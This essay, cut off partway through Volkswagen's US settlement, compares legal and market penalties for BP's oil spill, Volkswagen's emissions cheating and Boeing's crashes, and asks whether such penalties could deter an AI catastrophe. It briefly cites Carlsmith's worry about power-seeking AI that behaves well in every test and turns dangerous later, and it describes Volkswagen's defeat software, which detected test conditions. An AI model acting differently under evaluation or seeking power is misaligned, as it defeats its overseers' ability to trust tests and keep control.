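# Who punished BP, Volkswagen and Boeing, and whether such punishment could deter an AI catastrophe

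## Third-party harm and the ways a company can be punished for it

Third-party harm is harm that a company does to people who do not trade with it, such as a fisherman downstream of a factory or an asthmatic who lives beside a busy road. Economists call the company's customers, suppliers and investors, who do trade with it, second parties. When third-party harm comes to light, regulators, prosecutors and courts can impose a legal penalty, which here covers fines, damages and any settlement the company signs under threat of a lawsuit. Second parties can impose a market penalty by buying less, charging more or selling their shares.

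Three corporate disasters offer evidence about which group does most of the punishing. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers, and oil from a BP well ran into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. In September 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with a defeat device, software that makes emission controls work better in a test than on the road. In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed all 346 people on board.

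### Why the question arises for AI

People who worry about advanced AI have to explain why anyone would release a dangerous system. Carlsmith (2021) discusses this at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He examines whether AI systems might seek power in ways nobody intended, and whether humanity could permanently lose control to them. An unsafe technology does this kind of damage mainly when somebody uses it, and people tend not to use things that visibly fail. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, Carlsmith reasons, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time. Similarly, if nobody could give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect firms to have trouble making a profitable robot, rather than lots of robots killing people's cats.

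Failure is also expensive for the company that sold the product. Carlsmith gives the example of the 737 MAX, which he says cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. (He misdates the crashes to 2017.) These incentives raise the question of why anyone would deploy a system that will end up seeking power.

Part of Carlsmith's answer is that a system can be useful and behave well in every test but turn dangerous later, so buyers see no reason to avoid it. Another part is that deploying a risky system can be rational for a company but very bad for society, if the company's incentives don't reflect society's losses. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitters. When the household robot kills its owner's cat, the owner will want the money back, but the company faces no such direct response when the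 harm falls on people who never bought a robot.

Carlsmith sees limits to the comparison with climate change. A large enough AI catastrophe would harm the people who decided to deploy the system, perhaps immediately, whereas an emitter suffers only a small share of the damage it causes, and suffers it later. But any one deployment might add only a little to the total risk, so the danger to themselves may not restrain any of these people. He also grants that competition need not ruin safety. Drug companies compete to get to market first without an obvious race to the bottom, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have together raised the minimum standard.

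He does not say how much each of those three contributes, which matters a good deal for AI. If buyers punish companies for harming outsiders, companies face some discipline even where the law is weak. If only courts and regulators do so, a developer's caution depends on an applicable law, a company able to pay and, for the very worst harms, a court that still functions afterwards. The Boeing figures don't settle the question either. Customers cancelled the orders, but almost anyone could have imposed the "direct costs".

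### Why a cheated customer leaves and a polluter's customer may not

In the standard account of market penalties, a company is punished for harming people whose cooperation it continues to need, and they can withdraw that cooperation without a court order. As Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999) summarise it in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, a company that defrauds its customers loses sales, and one that cheats its employees or suppliers pays more for labour and materials or loses trade credit. Their examples are Sears, which lost money after systematic fraud was discovered at some of its car-repair centres, and Beech-Nut, which sold caramel-coloured sugar water as apple juice for infants.

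Recca (2004), in *Reputational Penalties for Corporations and the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, describes the same loss from the seller's side. Buyers pay extra for a product they expect to be good, and the company can no longer charge that premium once the product disappoints them.

To illustrate third-party harm, Karpoff and colleagues use the example of an electroplating company that tips toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and poisons the fish downstream. The fishermen have good reason to punish the company, but they can't do it through the market because they don't buy electroplating. The customers could take their business elsewhere, but they have little reason to, because the plating is as good as it was before. A motorist whose petrol company has fouled somebody else's beach is in the same position as those customers. The petrol works as well as it did before, switching brands may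 mean a longer drive or a higher price, and one motorist's custom is too small for the company to notice.

Karpoff and colleagues list several ways a company might be punished for harming third parties. Communities can retaliate, making it harder for a waste incinerator with a bad record to get its next site. Customers may boycott the company, and employees or suppliers who care about the environment may want better terms. Evidence that a firm falsified documents or dumped waste may also make customers doubt the safety of its products. Recca adds the stigma of dealing with an offender, and suggests that a solar panel maker convicted of pollution could expect to suffer if most of its customers were committed environmentalists.

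These replies describe different things. The customer who reads falsified documents as a warning about the product is protecting himself, as the standard account predicts. The solar-panel buyers are acting on behalf of strangers, but Recca offers them as an unusual case. Only a broad boycott by ordinary customers would show that markets generally protect outsiders. Recca expects market penalties to grow with national news coverage, because more customers then know what happened. BP, Volkswagen and Boeing all had extensive coverage, so they are a favorable test of the claim that stigma works.

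The answer affects how large fines ought to be. On the usual economic theory, the total expected penalty for an offence should equal the harm it does to society, so the law must impose whatever part of that penalty the market does not. When Karpoff and colleagues wrote, the US Sentencing Commission had been considering proposals, nearly all of which would have set higher fines for environmental crimes than for other business crimes. They point out that within this theory such a policy makes sense only if polluters lose little reputation. Studies of many companies mostly suggest that this is the case. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly through legal and regulatory penalties.

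### Whom each company harmed

The oil spill is the clearest of the three cases of third-party harm. It harmed fishermen, hotel owners and residents along the Gulf coast, few of whom had any dealings with BP that were relevant to their loss. BP's customers still got the petrol they paid for. The eleven people killed worked for BP's contractors and so were closer to the company, but most of the damage fell on outsiders.

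Volkswagen harmed both third parties and second parties with one piece of software. The third parties were the people who breathed the exhaust. The second parties were the car owners, whom Volkswagen deceived by selling them dirty diesels as clean ones. If customers then left the company, that would not by itself show that they cared about the harm to third parties, since they might have left only because they had been lied to.

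Boeing's customers were airlines, and the dead were the airlines' passengers and crew. Strictly speaking, the passengers were third parties, because they had bought tickets from an airline and nothing from Boeing. But the crashes also hurt Boeing's customers. The two airlines lost aircraft and employees, and every other airline with the model on order had to consider whether passengers would board it. An airline that cancels an order after a crash is protecting its own business. So the 737 MAX, the case Carlsmith cites, is weaker evidence than it may seem of how markets respond to harm to strangers. The oil spill is a closer comparison for an AI system that injures people who never used it.

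### A ledger of what a company pays

Headline figures for these disasters mix payments of very different origin. A fair comparison needs the same entries for each company.

| Entry | What belongs in it | Who makes the company pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Criminal and civil penalties paid to governments | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |
| Compensation to outsiders | Damages and settlements for people who do not trade with the company | Courts, or the threat of a suit |
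| Compensation to customers | Refunds, buybacks, damages, discounts | Courts and regulators, or customers with bargaining power |
| Clean-up and repair | Restoring what the company damaged; fixing the product | Mostly regulators and courts |
| Lost sales | Profit on orders that customers cancelled or never placed | Customers, unless a regulator has stopped the sale |
| Further loss of market value | Any fall in the company's value that the other entries do not explain | Investors, who expect worse business ahead |

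A company often pays less in fines than for forced compliance or clean-up. In the 283 environmental cases from 1980 to 1991 that Karpoff, Lott and Rankine collected, the average fine or damage award was $9.43 million, while forced compliance or clean-up cost an average of $59.97 million. A few huge cases raise both averages, but the median was also much higher for compliance or clean-up ($8 million) than for fines or damage awards ($600,000).

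Compensation to customers and lost sales can each result from legal or market pressure. Compensation is a legal penalty when a court orders it or a lawsuit threatens, and a market penalty when the company gives a discount because a large buyer might otherwise go to a competitor. A confidential settlement may be some of each. When a regulator grounds an aircraft or bans the sale of a car, the company loses sales without any customer choosing to leave, so counting all of that loss as a market penalty would overstate how much customers punished the company.

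### What a fall in the share price contains

Adding a company's fines to the fall in its stock-market value overstates its punishment, because it counts the fines twice. A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn for them in future, after it has paid its bills. When bad news arrives, investors immediately mark the share down for the fines, damages and clean-up they now expect, often years before the company pays.

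Economists therefore work by subtraction. They begin with an event study, which measures how far a share price moved on a piece of news beyond what the wider market explains. The unexplained part of the movement is the abnormal return. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its shares normally rise and fall one for one with the market. On the day of the news the market drops 1% and the shares drop 9%. The abnormal return is minus 8%, which comes to $8 billion. Suppose also that the company will owe $6 billion in fines, compensation and clean-up. Then:

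reputational loss = loss of market value − payments the company must make

= $8 billion − $6 billion = $2 billion

Anyone who added the two figures would report a punishment of $14 billion, when shareholders had lost 8.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, applied this method to companies that British financial regulators had penalised. As their VoxEU column of the same title explains, they took the abnormal return over the three days around each announcement and subtracted the fine and compensation, both as a share of the company's market value.

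Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, describe the remaining $2 billion as the fall in the present value of a company's cash flows when investors, customers and suppliers are expected to change their terms. They trace the procedure to the economist Sam Peltzman's 1981 work. On this definition, the $2 billion already includes lost future sales, so the profit on those sales must also be subtracted before anything is entered in the last line of the ledger.

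The remainder can also include profits that a company made by breaking the rules and will lose once it has to comply. Its shares should fall for that reason even if no customer thinks worse of it. Armour and colleagues checked for this among their British firms and ruled it out as the explanation. It would be harder to rule out for Volkswagen, which may have sold diesels that it could not have sold honestly at the same price.

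The method's weakest point is the amount it subtracts. The share price reflects what investors expected the company to pay on the day of the news, and nobody recorded that number. Researchers usually have to substitute another figure, such as the amount the company eventually paid, and this can change the result a great deal. Take the same $8 billion fall, and suppose investors saw a 90% chance that the company would owe $5 billion and a 10% chance that it would owe $30 billion. They expected it to pay $7.5 billion on average, so the true reputational loss was $0.5 billion. If the company ends up owing $5 billion, subtracting that amount gives a reputational loss of $3 billion, six times too large. The estimate can also be too low if the company ends up owing more than investors expected. Timing distorts the result too, because a payment spread over fifteen years reduces today's share price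 by less than its face value suggests.

News can also leak before an official announcement. In the United States, as Armour and colleagues describe, press rumours may come before the announcement of an investigation, the finding and the fine follow later, and private lawsuits may come after that. A researcher can add up the abnormal returns on all of these dates, but the return on each date also reflects unrelated news and leaves out the effect of whatever investors had already guessed.

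Armour and colleagues chose to study British cases from 2001 to 2011 because they avoided most of this. Regulators there said nothing in public until a case was over, then published the finding and the penalty together, and shareholder lawsuits rarely followed. The researchers therefore didn't have to guess how much investors expected a company to pay. British regulators have since begun to announce investigations early. BP, Volkswagen and Boeing faced years of claims after the first bad news, so any estimate of their reputational loss depends partly on a guess about how much investors feared the companies would have to pay.

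## Deepwater Horizon: who made BP pay

On the night of 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well BP was drilling about forty miles off Louisiana and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had leased from the contractor Transocean. Eleven of the 126 people on board died, and the rig sank two days later. The Coast Guard first estimated the leak at 1,000 barrels a day and within days raised that to 5,000. Government scientists eventually estimated that 4.9 million barrels had escaped before engineers stopped the flow in July. The Regulatory Review's *Stock Markets Fail to Punish Firms that Cause Harm* (2022) puts the spill at about twenty times the size of the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989.

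The government closed fishing grounds along much of the coast, and tourists stayed away from the hotels and restaurants there. The government also halted deepwater drilling while it reviewed safety, which put the crews of other companies' rigs out of work. BP set aside $100 million for those workers.

A presidential commission traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well. It concluded that many decisions that raised the risk also saved the companies time and money. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014), a study of how BP's customers reacted, quotes a Justice Department official who blamed BP's "culture of privileging profit over prudence".

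### A damages cap of $75 million

On paper, American law set a low limit on the damages BP would owe outsiders. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes the company responsible for a spill pay for the clean-up without limit. But for an offshore well, the Act capped all other damages, such as a fisherman's lost income or the harm to a marsh, at $75 million, roughly a thousandth of what the disaster has cost BP.

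The cap does not apply if gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the spill, or if the company or its contractor broke a federal safety rule. BP also gave it up. In June 2010, after a meeting at the White House, it agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims and cancelled its dividends for the rest of the year. In October it told the court that it would not rely on the cap.

No court had ordered BP to create the fund, but it belongs among the legal penalties because BP was facing a criminal investigation, many lawsuits and a government that controlled its access to the Gulf. BP would probably have lost the liability cap at trial anyway. A company that had been careless but had broken no rule could have kept the cap.

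Carl Barbier, the federal judge who heard the civil case in New Orleans, ruled in September 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent. He put 67% of the fault on BP, 30% on Transocean and 3% on Halliburton. By then the ruling mattered more for the fine than for the cap. The Clean Water Act at that time allowed a civil penalty of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or up to $4,300 in a case of gross negligence. Barbier later found that 3.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf, excluding the oil that BP had captured. For that amount of oil, the finding of gross negligence raised BP's maximum penalty under the Act from $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion.

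### The criminal case

BP settled with prosecutors in 2012. It pleaded guilty to eleven counts of manslaughter, two environmental misdemeanours and obstructing Congress by misleading it about how fast the oil was leaking. It agreed to pay $4 billion, of which only $1.26 billion was a criminal fine. Another $2.39 billion went to the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation for restoration work on the coast, and $350 million to the National Academy of Sciences. BP paid a further $525 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of American stock markets, for misleading investors about the leak.

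Two weeks after BP announced the plea, the Environmental Protection Agency barred it from new federal contracts, citing a lack of business integrity. Until March 2014 BP could not win new government fuel contracts or new drilling leases in the Gulf, though it kept the ones it had. The ban counts as a legal penalty because a regulator imposed it for BP's misconduct and the government's fuel buyers had no say in it. It is hard to classify because the government also bought fuel from BP and leased it drilling areas. If the Pentagon had simply preferred another supplier, that would have been a market penalty.

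The ban had opponents in Louisiana, the state the oil hit hardest, where many people worked for the oil industry. McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022), in *Penalties for industrial accidents*, recount that Mary Landrieu, a Democratic senator from the state, called on the agency to lift the ban, and that the British government lobbied Washington against excessive compensation. BP was bidding for new Gulf leases within a week of the ban ending.

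Prosecutors also charged four people who had worked for BP, but none went to prison. They accused the two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, of manslaughter, but dropped the last of those charges in 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received ten months' probation, while a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence. Another jury acquitted David Rainey, a former vice-president, of lying to investigators about the size of the leak. Kurt Mix, an engineer who had deleted text messages about the leak, won a new trial after his conviction and then pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Tony Hayward, the chief executive, resigned in 2010 and faced no charge. BP's shareholders therefore paid for nearly everything, although investigators had blamed decisions by particular managers and engineers.

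### The civil settlement and the running total

In 2015 BP settled with the federal government and the five Gulf states for up to $20.8 billion, and Barbier approved the deal the next year. RepRisk, a company that sells data on corporate misconduct, calls that sum a fine, but most of it was something else:

- $5.5 billion was the Clean Water Act penalty, 40% of the maximum.
- Up to $8.8 billion was for damage to natural resources, including $1 billion that BP had already promised for early restoration and up to $700 million for harm that might emerge later.
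- $4.9 billion went to the five states for their economic losses, and up to $1 billion to local governments.
- $600 million settled other federal claims, such as unpaid royalties on the lost oil.

By then BP had spent more than $14 billion stopping the leak and cleaning up. It was also paying fishermen, hotels and other businesses, at first from the $20 billion fund and later under a class settlement with no upper limit. BP first expected that settlement to cost $7.8 billion, but it cost several billion more.

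In January 2018 BP put its total charge for the spill at about $65 billion. The figure has hardly changed since, because new charges are now small. BP's *2025* results statement, published in February 2026, lists $31 million for the year. Fines in the strict sense came to about $7.3 billion, roughly a ninth of the total, and BP has not finished paying, so the Regulatory Review article is wrong to say that BP paid "over $60 billion in fines". BP paid $1.14 billion before tax in 2025 and still owed $7.26 billion at the end of that year. It expects to pay about $1.6 billion in 2026, and the instalments continue into the 2030s.

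BP records this debt at a discount, as the sum that would cover the future instalments if invested today. BP paid $1.14 billion during 2025, but the recorded debt fell by only $0.7 billion, mostly because the remaining instalments were a year closer and so discounted less.

Taxpayers bore part of the cost. Under American law, companies cannot deduct fines from their taxable profit, but they can generally deduct compensation and clean-up costs. In July 2016, BP estimated its total cost at $61.6 billion before tax and about $44 billion after tax. The difference, about $17.6 billion, is more than twice what BP paid in fines. How a settlement labels each payment therefore affects how much the company pays after tax. In the $20.8 billion deal, only $5.5 billion was clearly labelled as a penalty, which BP could not deduct.

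### What drivers did

Protesters picketed BP petrol stations, and the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called for a boycott. Barrage and colleagues measured how much business BP stations lost because of public anger. They had 2009 and 2010 prices from 5,526 stations in the eastern, midwestern and Gulf coast states. For 4,997 stations they also had the volume sold to holders of one fleet card, a payment card that businesses and public bodies give to their drivers.

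The researchers measured each station's margin as the pump price minus the average wholesale price in the state that week. They then compared the change in margins at BP stations after the spill with the change at other stations over the same period. If margins rose by five cents at the other stations but only four at BP's, they would attribute the one-cent difference to the spill. They chose comparison stations only from postal districts without a BP station, because a nearby rival might gain BP's customers or cut its own price to match.

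In May 2010, the first full month of the spill, BP stations' prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to those of other stations. This was about 18% of a petrol station's average mark-up of 16.3 cents. Sales to fleet-card holders fell by 4.2% in May and by 7.5% in June, when Google searches about the spill peaked.

The effect on price averaged 1.1 cents from late April to mid-September, and for the rest of the year the average was too small to distinguish from zero. But in December, sales were still almost 5% below what the comparison stations would predict. So some drivers punished BP for harming strangers, even though they had little reason to under the standard account of market penalties.

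However, drivers may have punished BP partly because they felt it had broken a promise to them. From 2000 to 2008 BP had advertised itself under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", with a new green and yellow sun logo, and surveys had ranked it the greenest of the big oil companies. If drivers who believed this felt deceived, we would expect the backlash to be worst where BP had advertised most.

Barrage and colleagues found the reverse, with prices falling less where BP had run more corporate advertising. BP might have advertised most where people already liked it, so the researchers needed differences in advertising that were unrelated to local opinion. They used the number of elections for mayor, governor and senator that each city held during the years of BP's advertising campaign, because political advertisements crowd out others and the law sets election dates long in advance. They estimated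 that an extra $3.6 million of advertising in a local market reduced the price fall by 1.4 cents, about as much as the whole average effect.

The protection also seems to have been stronger in districts with more hybrid cars and more support for environmental groups. Barrage and colleagues suggest that the campaign had persuaded people to attribute the spill to bad luck. If so, a company can buy some protection against its customers' anger without making its wells safer.

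### Who bore the lost sales

Most of those who lost money at the pumps had no part in the spill. Noguchi (2010), in *Gas Station Owners Pay The Price For BP Affiliation*, a National Public Radio report, described a couple with a station near Washington whose contract obliged them to buy BP's petrol until 2020. Most owners of America's 13,000 BP stations were independent franchisees like them, because BP had sold off its retail business.

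The total they lost can be estimated roughly. Suppose that each of the 13,000 stations normally sold 4,000 gallons a day, about the national average, and that all drivers reacted as the fleet-card holders did. Over the 150 days from late April to mid-September the stations would normally have sold 7.8 billion gallons. Then:

loss from lower prices = 7.8 billion gallons × 1.1 cents ≈ $86 million

loss from lower volume = 7.8 billion gallons × 4.2% × 16.3 cents ≈ $53 million

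That makes about $140 million. The same calculation for the rest of 2010, when the effects were smaller, adds about $50 million. The total of $190 million is about 0.3% of BP's $65 billion.

Each of these assumptions could be badly wrong. Fleet drivers use a card that somebody else pays for, and private motorists may have been more willing to drive past a BP station. But the loss was so much smaller than the legal bill that such errors would hardly matter. Even if the shortfall of late 2010 had lasted ten years, the loss would have been only about $2 billion, or 3% of the legal bill.

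BP's own share of the loss was probably smaller still. It could sell the petrol its stations did not take to other buyers at the wholesale price, and it sold its crude oil on a world market where the price does not depend on which company pumped it. BP would have lost more if it cut its wholesale prices to help the stations. Barrage and colleagues could not observe whether it did, because their wholesale price was a statewide average.

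Station owners could pass the punishment on to BP by changing brands. BP's share of stations fell by about 6% in the eight months after the spill in areas where it had advertised little, but the researchers detected no fall in areas where it had advertised heavily. They call this evidence only suggestive, since BP and its rivals may have changed their marketing in other ways at the same time. Changing brands would also have been a slow way to punish BP, because dealers sign long contracts.

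### What the public thought

BP's customers bought slightly less from it, but the public's opinion of the company collapsed. McGuire and colleagues used YouGov's daily surveys of how Americans rate brands, on a scale from −100 to +100. To estimate how BP would have scored without the spill, they built a synthetic control, a mix of other brands weighted to resemble BP before April 2010. Shell made up three-quarters of the mix, and the rest included Craigslist, Verizon and Walmart.

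After the explosion, BP's score fell more than 50 points below the mixture's. The abstract describes a decline of "approximately 50%" that persisted to the end of 2017, which is easy to misread because the gap was 50 points on a 200-point scale and it narrowed over time. BP closed almost half of the gap within eighteen months, and about 15 points remained in December 2017, more than seven years after the explosion.

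If the spill had also damaged Shell's standing, comparing BP mainly with Shell would have hidden part of the harm to BP. McGuire and colleagues therefore built separate synthetic controls, without oil companies, for Shell and seven other oil brands. They found no sign that any of these brands had suffered, and no significant spillover to other oil companies' share prices. Drivers directed their anger only at BP, even though petrol is much the same everywhere.

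BP fell 50 points in the polls, while fleet-card sales fell 4% to 8%. A company's public image can therefore be badly damaged even when its reputational loss as economists measure it, in money, is small.

### What investors lost, and why

BP's shares fell much further than its sales. Their closing price in New York dropped from $60.48 on the day of the explosion to $27.32 on 25 June. In *How Much Did The Gulf Oil Spill Actually Cost British Petroleum Shareholders?*, Boudreaux, Rao and colleagues (2013) added up BP's daily abnormal returns and found a loss of 38% to 41% over the first 34 trading days, and of 33% over about a year. Adding daily percentages exaggerates a long fall, because each drop applies to a price that has already shrunk. Compounding the 38% estimate instead gives a loss of about a third.

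A third is also the loss that Engelen (2018), in *Did BP Pay a Reputational Penalty for the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill?*, starts from. He asks whether investors were marking BP down for a damaged reputation, or only for the clean-up costs and legal penalties they expected. Public figures allow a rough attempt at the subtraction. BP was worth between $170 billion and $190 billion before the spill, so a third comes to about $60 billion. (Boudreaux and colleagues give a loss of "over $43 billion", which is hard to square with their own percentages.)

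The estimate of BP's reputational loss depends almost entirely on which bill is subtracted from the fall in its market value. Subtracting BP's eventual pre-tax cost of $61.6 billion leaves no reputational loss. But shareholders bear costs after tax, and subtracting the after-tax cost of $44 billion leaves about $16 billion. Allowing for the long payment schedule would add a few billion more. Subtracting the $23 billion bill that analysts were warning of in early May 2010 would leave $37 billion, but that comparison is unfair because the fall continued into June. VoxEU's *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* put the loss of market value up to 30 April at about $25 billion, close to what the analysts expected BP to pay.

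The timing of the fall also suggests that investors were thinking about what the spill would cost BP. In Boudreaux and colleagues' daily figures, BP's worst day was 1 June, with an abnormal return of −12%. BP had admitted over the preceding weekend that its attempt to plug the well with heavy mud had failed, and the Attorney General announced a criminal investigation on 1 June. The next worst day was 29 April, at −8%, just after the Coast Guard had raised its estimate of the leak fivefold. All of this news meant more oil to clean up, more claims or a larger fine, and none of it was about customers.

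Even the $16 billion is too high as a measure of what second parties did to BP. It includes the profits that investors expected BP to lose if the government restricted drilling or refused it new leases. It may also include a premium for the risk that the final bill would be much larger, which seemed quite possible in June 2010. The true market penalty could be a few billion dollars or close to nothing. On the after-tax figures, the legal bill accounts for roughly 70% or more of the fall.

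### Whether the lost value came back

McGuire and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion. They found no statistically significant decline in BP's returns in the first two years after the spill or in the five years that followed, and write that BP "seems to have escaped any long-term consequences" in the stock market. They take this as a reason to doubt that stock markets give companies enough incentive to be careful.

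A return is a change in price, though, so a share can earn normal returns after a fall without ever making up the loss. Suppose two shares both stand at 100. One drops to 67 in two months, and then both grow by 5% a year. A test of returns from the third month onward will show no difference between them, but the first share will still be worth a third less than the second.

A test that includes the months of the fall can still miss the loss. A loss of a third, spread over two years, is about 1.4% a month, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary movements of a single company's shares. In one test, McGuire and colleagues estimated that BP's abnormal return was 1.1 percentage points a month lower in the two years after the spill than before it. That adds up to about 27%, but the result was far from statistically significant. They acknowledge that some readers might consider such a loss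 economically important, and that BP's shares never recovered from the initial drop.

The other test compared BP with a mixture of 187 large American companies. By July 2017, BP's total return had only recovered to its early 2007 level, while the mixture had grown by roughly 200%. This gap was not significant either (p = 0.20), because 36 of the 187 companies departed further from their own benchmarks. ExxonMobil and Shell, which had no spill, also departed further than BP. Oil companies in general fell behind the rest of the market in those years, so the test could not separate the effect of the spill from the industry's weak returns.

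Edison Group's *bp — Solid Q325 results, portfolio progress* shows BP's shares at £5.59 in London in June 2026, against about £6.55 on the day of the explosion. The difference doesn't measure the spill's effect, because oil prices and BP's strategies changed over those sixteen years. But the share price can't be used as proof that shareholders got their money back.

Shareholders did lose a great deal, probably permanently, so the headline that stock markets failed to punish BP is misleading. It would be just as misleading to cite the lost third as evidence that markets punish companies for harming outsiders, because most of it was the legal bill, which investors had expected.

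### BP's ledger

The legal amounts in the completed ledger are before tax. The figure for private claims is the $65 billion minus the other entries, so it also includes legal costs and the effects of discounting.

| Entry | Amount | Who made BP pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $7.3 billion: Clean Water Act penalty $5.5 billion, criminal fine $1.3 billion, securities penalty $0.5 billion | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |
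| Clean-up and repair | About $25.5 billion: response and clean-up $14 billion, natural-resource damages up to $8.8 billion, restoration and research under the guilty plea $2.7 billion | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |
| Compensation to outsiders | About $32 billion: private claims about $26 billion, states and local governments up to $5.9 billion | Courts, or the threat of a suit |
| Other federal claims | $0.6 billion | Regulators and courts |
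| **Total legal penalty** | **About $65 billion, of which BP still owed $7.3 billion at the end of 2025; tax relief covered more than a quarter of the total** | |
| Compensation to customers | None of any size | |
| Lost petrol sales | About $0.2 billion by the end of 2010, mostly a loss to independent station owners | Customers |
| Further loss of market value | Between nothing and about $16 billion | Investors, who expected worse business or tighter regulation |

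## Volkswagen's emissions cheating: who made the company pay

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and react in the air to form ozone and fine particles. In the 2000s Volkswagen wanted to sell more diesel cars in the United States, where the limits on these gases were much stricter than in Europe. Its EA 189 engine relied on a storage catalyst, which traps nitrogen oxides in a material such as barium and then converts them into nitrogen and carbon dioxide (*Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal*, 2019). To clear the trap, the engine has to burn extra fuel, which also wears out the soot filter. Volkswagen's engineers could not find a way to meet the American limit on the road with a car they thought customers would buy.

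### How the software worked and how road tests exposed it

The engineers wrote software that recognised the official test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software checked whether the car's speed, running time and surrounding air pressure matched the test conditions. If they did, it ran the emission controls at full strength, and on the road it turned them down. *Beyond a One-Time Scandal* (Schmidt, 2016) reports that cars with the two-litre engine could emit up to 40 times the American limit of 70 milligrams a mile.

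Volkswagen also admitted, in the statement of facts that accompanied its 2017 guilty plea, that it had refined the cheating software after some cars broke down. Its engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained their exhaust systems. They made the software check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, since nobody steers during a test on rollers. Volkswagen then installed the new software in cars already sold, and told owners and regulators that the update would make the cars run better.

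The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, uncovered the problem by paying West Virginia University to measure exhaust on real roads. It had expected American diesels to do well. The university's engineers put portable instruments in a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat, and found the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. They published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars that December, but California's regulator tested them again and found they still emitted too much.

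The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, which the company could not sell without approval. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to them that it had used a defeat device. The EPA made the matter public on 18 September with a formal notice about 482,000 cars, and in November it issued a second notice about larger engines. Volkswagen said it had installed the EA 189 engine in about eleven million vehicles worldwide.

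Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* maintains that no member of its management board knew of the software until the summer of 2015. Investors dispute this in court. The report adds that the people handling the matter expected manageable costs, similar to those other carmakers had faced. An American law firm had told them that such cases ended in amicable settlements. Yet the Clean Air Act allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 for each car, plus $3,750 for each defeat device, or about $20 billion in all. If Volkswagen's account is true, its managers gave more weight to what regulators had usually done than to what the law allowed.

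### The people who breathed the exhaust

Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated that the excess emissions from the 482,000 cars between 2008 and 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 150. They used sales records to estimate how far the cars had driven, and multiplied that distance by the excess emissions that the West Virginia engineers had measured. They distributed the resulting pollution over a map of American roads, then used a model of atmospheric chemistry to calculate how much extra ozone and fine-particle pollution people had breathed. They estimated the deaths from this exposure using the risks found in a large American Cancer Society study.

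They obtained the interval by running this calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. It may still be too narrow, because the emission figures came from thirteen drives in two cars, and different models of traffic pollution can give death counts that differ by a factor of two. *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen's Lack of Compliance* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses the EPA's risk model and estimates 5 to 50 deaths for each year the cars stayed on the road.

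Scientists still argue about how much harm nitrogen dioxide does by itself at the levels now common in city air. *Nitrogen-Dioxide Remains a Valid Air Quality Indicator* points out that people who live beside busy roads breathe it together with soot and metals, so researchers can't easily separate the effects. This dispute does not affect Barrett and colleagues' estimate, which counts only deaths from the ozone and particles that nitrogen oxides help form.

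The extra pollution caused illness more often than death. Alexander and Schwandt (2022), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, used the spread of the cheating cars across American counties as a natural experiment. Families did not know these cars were dirty, so they could not have moved to avoid them. Where the cars raised total exhaust pollution by 10%, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9% and the rate of acute asthma attacks among children rose by 8%.

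Europe had many more of the cars and more people living near them. Chossière, Malina and colleagues (2017), several of whom had worked on the American estimate, used much the same method in *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles in Germany*. They estimated that excess emissions up to 2015 from 2.6 million cars sold in Germany would cause 1,200 early deaths across Europe, about twenty times the American figure. The European limit was looser than the American one, and the cars exceeded it about fourfold on average. In *Valuing the human health damage caused by the fraud of Volkswagen*, Oldenkamp, van Zelm and Huijbregts (2016) estimated that excess emissions from 2009 to 2015, from about nine million cars sold across Europe and the United States, caused the loss of about 45,000 years of healthy life.

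### What Volkswagen paid in the United States

In 2016 Volkswagen settled with the American government, California and the owners of its two-litre cars, and a few months later it settled over the larger engines. Under the main deal, owners could sell the car back at its trade-in value from just before the scandal and receive a further $5,100 to $10,000. Owners who kept the car could have it repaired and still receive the extra money. More than 86% of those who completed a claim gave the car back.

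In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars on the strength of false statements. Employees had destroyed thousands of documents once they knew that an investigation was coming. The main American payments were:

- more than $9.5 billion to owners and lessees, by the Federal Trade Commission's count in 2020;
- $4.3 billion in federal penalties, of which $2.8 billion was the criminal fine and $1.5 billion settled civil claims;
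- $2.9 billion to a trust that pays for cutting nitrogen oxides, for example by replacing old diesel school buses;
- $2 billion over ten years for electric-car charging stations and for promoting electric cars;
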